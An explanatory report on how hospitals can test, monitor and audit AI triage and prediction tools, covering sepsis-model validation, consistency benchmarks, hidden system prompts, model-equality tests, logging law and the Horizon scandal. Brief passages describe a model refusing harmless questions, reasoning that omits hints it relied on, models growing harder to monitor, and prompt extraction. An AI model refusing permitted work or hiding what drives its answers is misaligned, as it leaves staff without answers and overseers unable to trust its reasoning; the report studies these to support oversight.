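| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds show why one hospital's results are a poor guide for another. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and it could not have predicted this from Emory's results. The model performed worse at the two specialist centres, probably because their patients were sicker and developed sepsis later in their stay.

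The last row of the table concerns patients left out of the accuracy figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. Patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score, and the researchers excluded them. These patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

All four health systems had retrained the model, so the study cannot show how it performs as delivered. The live alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues thought this probably had little effect, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived.

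Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston, avoided the problem by running the model for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used.

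The mix of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who were sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from septic patients. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A vendor could truthfully publish the 0.89 figure to a hospital that cares mainly about admitted patients.

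The method of counting can have a similar effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives the second version's AUROC at Tufts as 0.86 when the researchers counted each patient once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The higher figure is relevant to a hospital deciding which patients to watch closely during their stay, and the lower one to a nurse deciding how to respond to the current score.

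An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health-care journalist at TechTarget, that most of the studies in the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues covered first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to validate models locally. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic also gives customers full details of how it developed the second version. These details improve on a single range of AUROC values, but only a local test can show which threshold suits a particular hospital.

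### Right once and right every time

The sepsis model always returns the same score for the same data, but the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two nurses who type in the same symptoms may get different advice. A single accuracy figure does not show how often the advice differs.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests models with questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and questions within a family differ only in details such as names or clause order. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times.

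If a model answers a question correctly on *c* of the 6 tries, the chance that 4 tries drawn from those 6 are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The score for a family is the product of this figure over its four questions, so it is the chance of getting 16 answers right out of 16. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the last one 5 times out of 6. Its ordinary accuracy is about 96%. Its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

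The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Models also differed more on family scores. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on family scores. Refusals caused a small part of that gap, as Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. A refusal leaves an emergency department nurse without an urgency level, so a hospital should count it as a failure too.

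About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. A triage assistant's correct answer about a patient with "chest pain and sweating" is therefore limited evidence that it will answer correctly about a patient with "sweating and chest pain".

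Scores depended heavily on how much a model reasoned before answering. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 92.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 74.3% at its lowest. More reasoning takes more time and costs more, and in the triage example the software firm chooses the setting. A hospital that reads a high score in a system card should ask which setting produced it and which one its own product uses.

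These figures do not estimate how often a triage assistant will be wrong. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for a product that works from typed notes. The models also had no system prompt and no tools. People make mistakes on easy questions too. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody measured how consistent the humans were. Still, the test gives a hospital a good reason to run each of its own cases several times, with small changes in wording.

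### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose the hospital runs 150 different cases through its triage assistant and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^150. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

so the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%. A quicker way to get the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of cases. In a department that sees 50,000 patients a year, a 2% error rate would still mean 1,000 errors. The 150 cases must also be separate ones that resemble the department's real patients. Running 25 cases six times each shows how consistent the assistant is, but it does not provide 150 independent cases.

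Comparing two products takes many more. Suppose one has an error rate of 2% and the other 3%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of cases it needs for each product is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The same calculation applies when a hospital wants to know whether a vendor has changed its model. Running the same cases through both products can reduce the number of cases needed, because only those on which the products differ help show which is better. At best, if the better product makes no mistakes that the other avoids, about 800 cases are enough. If the two products' mistakes are unrelated, the hospital still needs about 3,800.

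Testing on real patients is even slower for serious conditions, because they are rare. Two small, remote hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system had 102 sepsis cases between them during the five and a half months of the silent test, under the definition used to train the Epic model. At that rate, one such hospital would need about 34 years to collect 3,800 cases. Invented cases are quicker to produce, but a clinician has to decide the right answer to each one, which would take more than 300 hours for 3,800 cases at five minutes each.

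Telling an error rate of 2% from one of 6% takes about 370 cases per product, but small deployers can find large faults with far fewer. Epic's original sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan, and a hospital would notice a fault of that size after a few dozen cases of sepsis. A small hospital should therefore test for gross failures before it switches a product on, but should not treat a clean result as proof that the product is as good as a rival.

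### Pooled testing

Hospitals that use the same product can detect smaller differences by combining their test results. If 26 hospitals each ran 150 cases through two products, they would have 3,900 cases for each product. They can do this without sharing patient records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each of the four health systems analysed its own data and shared only the results.

The hospitals would have to agree on what counts as an error, since the choice of definition alone moved the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 in Boston. They would also need to run the same version of the product with the same settings, which perhaps only the vendor can confirm.

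An average over many hospitals can mislead any one of them. When Patel and colleagues combined the studies of the original sepsis model, they attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. The pooled average of 0.65 was too low for the hospital that scored 0.72 and far too high for the one that scored 0.54. Pooling works best for faults that the product has everywhere, such as giving inconsistent answers to the same note. Each hospital still needs its own smaller test to set its alert threshold and check how the product performs on the kinds of patient it sees most.

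A confidentiality clause could prevent all of this if it treats test results as the vendor's secret. A small hospital may therefore benefit more from permission to share results with other customers than from permission to publish them, because its 150 cases would be too few for a strong paper but still useful when pooled with other customers' results.

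## System prompts, silent updates and proof of which model is running

A hospital's tests show how its triage assistant behaved on the day of testing. The assistant's advice can change the next morning even if nobody has changed the model's weights, because the urgency level it gives for a nurse's note also depends on several other things, very few of which the hospital can read.

### The layers around the model

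Besides the software firm's system prompt, the model may receive instructions from the developer and a few lines that the hospital wrote, such as the names of its wards. A filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden content, may check the input, and another may check the answer. A router may choose which of several models answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer.

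Serving software then runs the chosen model. Its settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the precision at which it stores the weights. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, known as quantisation, saves memory and money but slightly changes the model's answers. A model stored at half a byte per weight instead of two takes up a quarter of the space.

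| Layer | Who controls it | Can the hospital read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own instructions | Hospital, if the product allows any | Yes |
| The software firm's system prompt | Software firm | Only if the firm agrees |
| The developer's instructions | Developer | Only if the developer publishes them |
| Filters | Developer, cloud company or software firm | Rarely, though staff may see a refusal |
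| Routing | Developer or software firm | Only if the product reports which model answered |
| Serving software and its settings | Whoever runs the model, though the software firm chooses some settings | Usually not |

The system prompt would be the easiest hidden layer to disclose, because it is ordinary text that a doctor could read in a few minutes. The software firm may still object, because if it has trained no model of its own, the prompt may be a large part of what it sells. But prompts are hard to keep secret. techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that people have extracted them from chatbots with carefully worded requests.

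### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

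xAI had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised stricter checks and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. As The Decoder (2025) pointed out, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

According to xAI, the fault was entirely in the prompt, so an inspector with a full copy of the weights would have found nothing wrong, and any test results published before 14 May would have given no warning. Users noticed because the replies were so strange. But if an edit made the triage assistant slightly slower to rate chest pain as urgent, a nurse might not notice for months.

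xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website that keeps a history of every edit to a file. Anyone can now see what the company says it changed, and when. But the published file is a copy, and readers cannot check that xAI's servers use the same text. An employee who can bypass review could alter the live prompt and leave the public one alone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

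In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major AI companies to have made their system prompts public, according to techyes. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps, but these do not apply to its API, which the software firm in the triage example would use to reach the model. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave, but in 2025 it did not routinely publish ChatGPT's system prompts, the text the model actually received.

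Neither document would help the hospital much. The software firm wrote the instructions that turn a general model into a triage assistant, and those matter most to the hospital. A right to read the prompt therefore has to bind the integrator. It should also cover earlier versions, with their dates, so that the hospital can investigate past incidents.

### US federal procurement

The US government is a large enough customer to set its own terms. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and it tells officials to avoid demanding weights where practicable. Its purpose is political, but a hospital could also request those disclosures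 without asking for the weights.

The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set two levels of disclosure. For every new purchase of a language model, an agency must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy
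- model, system or data cards
- guides for users
- a way to report bad outputs

System prompts belong instead to an "enhanced" level, which an agency may choose if its planned use calls for more information. This level also includes the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and anything that a vendor other than the developer has added, such as its own prompts, filters or fine-tuning. An agency could therefore use it to ask an integrator for its prompt. An agency that requests only the minimum gets little more than developers already publish.

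Vought again advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. He also told them to make the disclosure requirements material to payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But he acknowledged that an agency buying through an intermediary can learn only as much as the developer is willing to share. Hickok (2026) criticised the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying weak scrutiny to existing contracts. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

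The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent most of 2026 drafting a standard clause for buying language models. The June draft said contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the March draft had no such protection and attributes the addition to industry pressure. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft also barred contractors from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model through its system prompt or other settings.

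The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed most of the language on ideology. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its ordinary regulations that remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

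The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the product as configured for its users. These tests cover the prompt, the filters and the router together, even if the agency cannot read any of them. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. A vendor therefore could not use a standard ban on benchmarking to stop the tests. A veterans' hospital that bought its triage assistant under a GSA contract containing the clause would have this right, but a private hospital would have to negotiate for it.

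### Testing whether the model has changed

A vendor can change any of these layers without telling its customers. Comparing one old answer with one new one reveals little, because a language model rarely words a reply the same way twice. The hospital needs to know whether the distribution of answers has shifted.

Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to AI services. Their test works as follows:

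1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set had 25, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, and as many from the service under test, using the same settings. With 25 prompts, this gives 250 answers in each sample.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character.
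4. Calculate the distance between the two samples.
5. Check whether chance alone could explain a distance that large.

The distance in step 4 is known as the maximum mean discrepancy. If *R* is the average similarity of two reference answers, *S* that of two answers from the service, and *M* that of one answer from each, then

distance = *R* + *S* − 2*M*

Suppose all three averages are 12 matching characters. The distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, so the two samples look alike. Now suppose the service's answers match each other at 14 positions but match the reference at only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8, because each set of answers resembles itself more than it resembles the other.

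Even two samples from the same model will seldom have a distance of exactly zero. For step 5, the tester can pool all 500 answers, split them at random into two groups of 250 and calculate the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how large a distance chance alone produces. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

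Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, either by quantising them, which means rounding their weights to fewer bits, or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies text as machine-written. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% threshold, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected the mildest rounding, to 16 bits per weight, much less often.

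It also detected fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from an encyclopedia, so a tester may not need to guess which subject a vendor's retraining covered. However, the researchers tried this on only one small model.

### Eleven of 31 services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could run the original model for comparison. They ran each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the runs showed a difference from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version.

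Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed their audits, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. One Perplexity model differed from the original Llama about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. No audit cost more than a dollar. When the researchers wrote, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that could alter a model's answers.

One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The results show that two companies can sell different products under the same model name, but the services have probably changed a great deal since 2024, so the results are no guide to which company to buy from today.

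A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distance and the gap in accuracy on a set of programming problems. The test also does not reveal the cause, since quantisation, a hidden prompt or a wrong temperature setting could each produce the same result.

### Testing a closed model

Later methods extract more information from each answer. The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It checks how highly the trusted copy ranks the words the service chose. If the two models are the same, those ranks should be spread evenly. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such tests, which compare spreads of answers, with checks that use the same random seed for both models. The seed fixes the random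 choices, so a checker can compare the answers word by word.

These methods assume that someone trustworthy can run the model, but the hospital has no copy of a closed model. Gao and colleagues suggest using an earlier sample from the same service as the reference. The hospital could write 25 invented notes on the day it accepts the product, save ten answers to each, then submit the same notes every week and compare the new answers with the saved ones. A failed test would mean that something had changed since that day, but a passed test could not show which model the hospital was using originally.

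If the triage assistant shows only an urgency level, each answer carries far less information than a paragraph would, so the hospital needs many more runs to detect a small change. It might do better to ask the software firm for the model's full text, or to have the firm run the test. With a 1% threshold and a weekly test, the hospital should expect a false alarm about once every two years. The test notes should look like ordinary ones, because a dishonest vendor that recognised them could send them to the old model.

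### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A service can get worse without anyone intending it. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had degraded its Claude models over the previous weeks. It blamed infrastructure errors and said that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load.

The first fault was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to Anthropic servers set up for much longer documents. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions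 for the chips. The bug sometimes made the serving software leave the most likely next word out of the options it chose from.

Anthropic's evaluations missed much of this, partly because the models often recovered from isolated errors. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The company opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints had grown.

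The hospital's weekly test would probably have missed the routing fault at first as well. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, only about 2 of 250 answers come from the wrong servers. At 16%, about 40 would, and the test would be much more likely to detect the fault. But a hospital that ran the test on a quiet day would have missed the worst hour.

### Version pinning

Version pinning is a developer's promise to serve one fixed version of a model until a stated date. Developers often put the version's date in its name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The software firm can request that exact version instead of the newest one, and the hospital can require the firm to do so.

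Pinning rules out planned replacements, but the promise usually covers only the weights. The software firm can still edit its prompt, and the developer can still change its filters or serving software. All three of Anthropic's faults affected models whose names stayed the same. The hospital also has to trust the promise unless it can check it.

Pinning a model version burdens both sides. The developer has to keep old models running on expensive hardware, and the hospital goes without improvements, possibly including safety fixes. Every pinned version also has an end date. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the Sonnet 4.5 version named above 61 days later, on 30 November. A hospital with no test cases ready would have to prepare thousands in that time to detect a small difference in error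 rates. OpenAI was due to shut down its evaluation tool on the same day, so a customer that kept its test cases there would also have had to move them by then.

### Change notices

The GSA clause provides a template for notice terms. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version change or 15 days for a minor one. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. During the overlap, a customer can run the same cases through both models, and if the new one fails, the customer still has the old one while looking for an alternative.

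Separately, the contractor must report any change that makes answers worse or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it, even if the model keeps its name. The report must describe the change's purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. Because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change, notice of Anthropic's routing fault could have come weeks after the first bad answers.

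The duties are weaker if another company controls the model. A contractor in the software firm's position has five business days to pass on the developer's retirement notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Customers who buy through an integrator, as most hospitals would, may get less warning. Before signing, they can ask the integrator to secure a longer notice period from the developer.

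The clause also covers routing. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for a record of every routing decision and the reasons for it. The final version calls for a summary, and only to the extent that the system makes and records such decisions. Even a bare record of which model answered would let a hospital check whether the product had switched models partway through a test.

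Notices cost the hospital little, but they depend on the vendor's honesty and on how well it monitors its own service.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation provides evidence that does not rest on the vendor's word alone. Manufacturers build a secret key into some processors. When the serving software starts, the processor calculates its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the software changes. The fingerprint can also cover the model's weights if the software's designers have arranged for it. The processor signs the fingerprint with its key, and the customer uses the manufacturer's public records to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

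The hospital could compare the signed fingerprint with one it recorded on the day of its tests. A match would show that the machine had loaded the same weights and software. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so the developer reveals no trade secret. The same method can help show that a running product uses the source code an expert reviewed.

The hospital also needs to know that its notes reach the machine that produced the signature. Otherwise, a vendor could attest one machine and send the notes to another. Engineers can prevent this by making the encrypted connection end inside the attested machine. In the triage example, the software firm's program would connect to that machine, so the firm would have to check the evidence or pass it to the hospital.

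An attestation covers only what goes into the fingerprint. If the fingerprint leaves out the system prompt, someone could make a change like the one to Grok without affecting the signature. A match also does not show that the software works properly. Anthropic's compiler bug could have passed, because the processor would have signed the faulty program just as it would a sound one. The hospital would still need its weekly test to notice that the answers had become worse.

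Attestation is also the most expensive of these protections, and the hospital cannot add it alone. The developer or cloud company needs suitable processors, has to rebuild part of its serving system and may lose some speed. It must also issue a new fingerprint after every software update, even a minor one. Customers have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have defeated the protections of such processors using physical access, which the company running the data centre also has.

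Cryptographers have developed proofs of correct computation that do not require trust in the hardware. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove that an image model with 68 million weights had computed a single prediction correctly. That model is about a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-weight language model. A 41-minute wait for each patient would be too long for an emergency department, but it might be acceptable to an investigator checking one disputed answer.

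## Logs and records of the model's reasoning

A hospital can use tests and change notices to learn how its triage assistant generally behaves. But if a patient's family asks why the assistant rated the patient as non-urgent on a particular night, the hospital has to check the log.

### What a log must contain

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with an aching jaw and nausea. The nurse types a note, the AI triage assistant suggests level 4 out of 5, which means she can wait, and the nurse agrees. Three hours later, a doctor finds that she is having a heart attack. Her family complains, and the hospital appoints an investigator, who needs eight kinds of record.

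| Entry | What the investigator might learn | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the note mentioned the jaw pain | Hospital, and usually the software firm |
| Retrieved material, which the program looks up and adds to the note | Whether the assistant used an outdated chest pain protocol | Software firm only |
| System prompt | Whether someone had recently edited the instructions | Software firm only, and developer only for its own layer |
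| Model version | Which model answered | Software firm has the name, but only the developer knows the exact serving software |
| Settings | How much the model reasoned, and how random its choice of words was | Software firm only, and developer only for settings it controls |
| Output | Whether the full answer mentioned the heart but the screen left it out | Hospital has the urgency level, but only the software firm has the full text |
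| Tool calls, the model's requests to other programs | Whether a request for an old heart tracing failed | Software firm only, unless the hospital runs the other program |
| Human action | Whether the nurse considered overriding the advice | Hospital only |

Every entry needs the same request number and a time from an agreed clock, or the investigator cannot match one company's records to another's.

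With a full log, the investigator can run the case again, but one rerun proves little because the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose the note called the woman a "frequent attender", and the investigator runs the case 100 times with the note as written and 100 times without those two words. If level 4 comes up 60 times with the phrase and 10 times without it, the phrase very probably affected the advice. The investigator can do this only while the developer still offers the same version of the model, so the hospital should not wait long after a complaint.

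### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the provider (the software firm in this example) to keep the resulting logs, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to do the same. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

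For most systems, Article 12 sets out the purposes of logs (spotting risks and monitoring the system in use) but does not list what they must contain. It gives a list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A vendor of a triage assistant could therefore argue that a log without the system prompt complies.

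Articles 19 and 26(6) also cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If the product shows the hospital only an urgency level, the hospital has little to keep. The software firm has to keep its own logs. A developer that only supplies the general-purpose model is not the provider of the triage assistant, so Article 19 does not cover its records of routing or serving software. The hospital can narrow the gap by requiring the software firm to send it a full log entry for every request, which would put those entries under the hospital's control. Six months is also a short time to keep logs in medicine, where a negligence claim may arrive years after the injury.

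These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. Emergency triage is one of the listed uses. If the assistant is also a medical device, the hospital should ask the vendor which date it is working to.

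### Exports and deletion

The records a business customer can export depend on how it buys the model. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both let large customers of their chat products export conversations and records of user activity through a compliance interface. Customers who built on the API, as the software firm does, were largely expected to keep their own records, and OpenAI by default deleted API inputs and outputs within about 30 days. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI could copy each request and response into the customer's own storage, but only if the customer switched this on. A software firm that never did so may have no records to give the hospital. These exports generally cover what the customer sent and received, but not the developer's own filters and routing.

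Many hospitals prefer "zero data retention", under which the developer stores neither the request nor the answer. This protects patients' privacy, and EU law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. But if the software firm loses its own copy, or someone accuses the firm of altering it, the developer has no second copy to replace it or check it against.

Disputes over deletion have already reached the courts. Cen and colleagues describe a Canadian visa case in which the applicant could not obtain the spreadsheets immigration officers had used, which the authorities deleted daily. They also report that by June 2025 a US court had ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, even for chats that users had deleted. OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds. A court order may therefore override a developer's promise to delete data, unless the developer never stored the data.

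The hospital can have both privacy and a reliable record if it keeps the full log itself and the developer keeps only a fingerprint of each request and answer. An investigator could later check the hospital's log against those fingerprints. Storing the log would cost little, since 50,000 patients a year at 20 kilobytes per decision would need about one gigabyte. Controlling who can read it is harder, and matters because the log would contain thousands of people's symptoms.

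### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The investigator would want to read it, but by mid-2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were generally showing customers of their main reasoning models only a summary, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on the full text. A summary is weak evidence because, if the jaw pain is missing from it, the investigator cannot tell whether the model overlooked the symptom or the summary left it out.

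The full text would be better, and sometimes very useful. For example, it might show that the model misread the patient's age. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. They also warn that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

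The main problem with records of a model's reasoning is that they can leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to exam-style questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time on average. The triage assistant could likewise give weight to "frequent attender" while its written reasoning discusses only nausea. Running the note with and without the phrase is therefore better evidence of the phrase's effect than the written reasoning, although the reasoning may suggest which phrases to test.

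Written reasoning may also become less informative as models get better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning and at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines both abilities. Models that predict text better before any further training also tend to reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can increase the model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models, including through their visible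 reasoning, are weakening.

A hospital can still try to preserve the full text without insisting on reading it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs have offered reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer stores and sends back so the model can continue a task. The software firm could save this encrypted text with the rest of the log. Its contract with the developer could require the developer to keep the key for as long as the hospital keeps the log, and to decrypt the text for an investigator after a serious incident.

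### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, is conventional software, but the Post Office was, like the hospital, a deployer that relied on a supplier's records to make decisions about other people. Subpostmasters, who run most branches, had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters and branch staff in England and Wales between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, relying on Horizon data to prove the losses. Senior people knew that the system could make errors, but the inquiry found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

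Nearly 600 subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled on how Horizon had worked. The Post Office could consult its own management reports at any time, but Fujitsu held the audit data, which included every keystroke in a branch. This mattered in a dispute at the Lepton branch in October 2012. The management reports showed that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment, and the Post Office made him pay that amount. He denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data, which showed that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. The clocks in the two sets of records also differed by an hour.

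The Post Office could request audit data, but its contract limited how much. Under a Fujitsu procedure (2007), any request above the yearly limit had to wait until the following year, and each request could cover at most 31 consecutive days at one branch. The court heard that extra requests cost hundreds of pounds each, and saw documents suggesting that the charge had deterred the Post Office. In submissions to the inquiry, Fujitsu (2024) replied that the contracts from the end of 2002 to August 2006 had no charge per request, only an annual fee that rose with the limit, and that the Post Office had agreed to the limits and could have renegotiated them.

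The Post Office often did not request audit data. Fujitsu's submissions list eight of the inquiry's case studies in which the Post Office apparently obtained none. The judge held that it should have consulted the data whenever it was in dispute with a subpostmaster, and that the cost was no excuse. A right to see a log would not have helped these subpostmasters unless someone had also required the Post Office to use it.

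Subpostmasters had even less information. They could see their own transaction records for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and Horizon had no button for disputing a figure.

The court found that Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had made it. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users' access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when those users logged on and off. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. The Post Office had made misleading public statements about remote access, and the judge thought that Fujitsu might not have told even the Post Office the full extent of its powers. A hospital that relies on the software firm's log therefore needs a second log covering everyone who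 can alter the first, and a copy or fingerprint of the first log that the firm's staff cannot access.

The audit data had faults, although the contract required an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), submitted to the inquiry, describes a six-day gap in August 2000. Tapes had failed at both data centres, and a courier then lost one of them. Fujitsu reportedly recovered all but one day's data from other sources. In other incidents, extracts omitted transactions or contained duplicates. Fujitsu found about 2,400 requests for audit data since November 2002 and said it could not check the reliability of the data it had supplied for each one.

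The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who had run the Marine Drive branch, and disclosed to him a spreadsheet of selected fields from early 2004, such as the user, time, product and value. When the inquiry asked for the original files behind two pages of the spreadsheet, Fujitsu could not find them, so those pages could no longer be checked against the originals. Fujitsu's archive now goes back only to about June 2007. Patterson could not confirm that this kind of extract alone would have let a subpostmaster tell whether Horizon was working properly.

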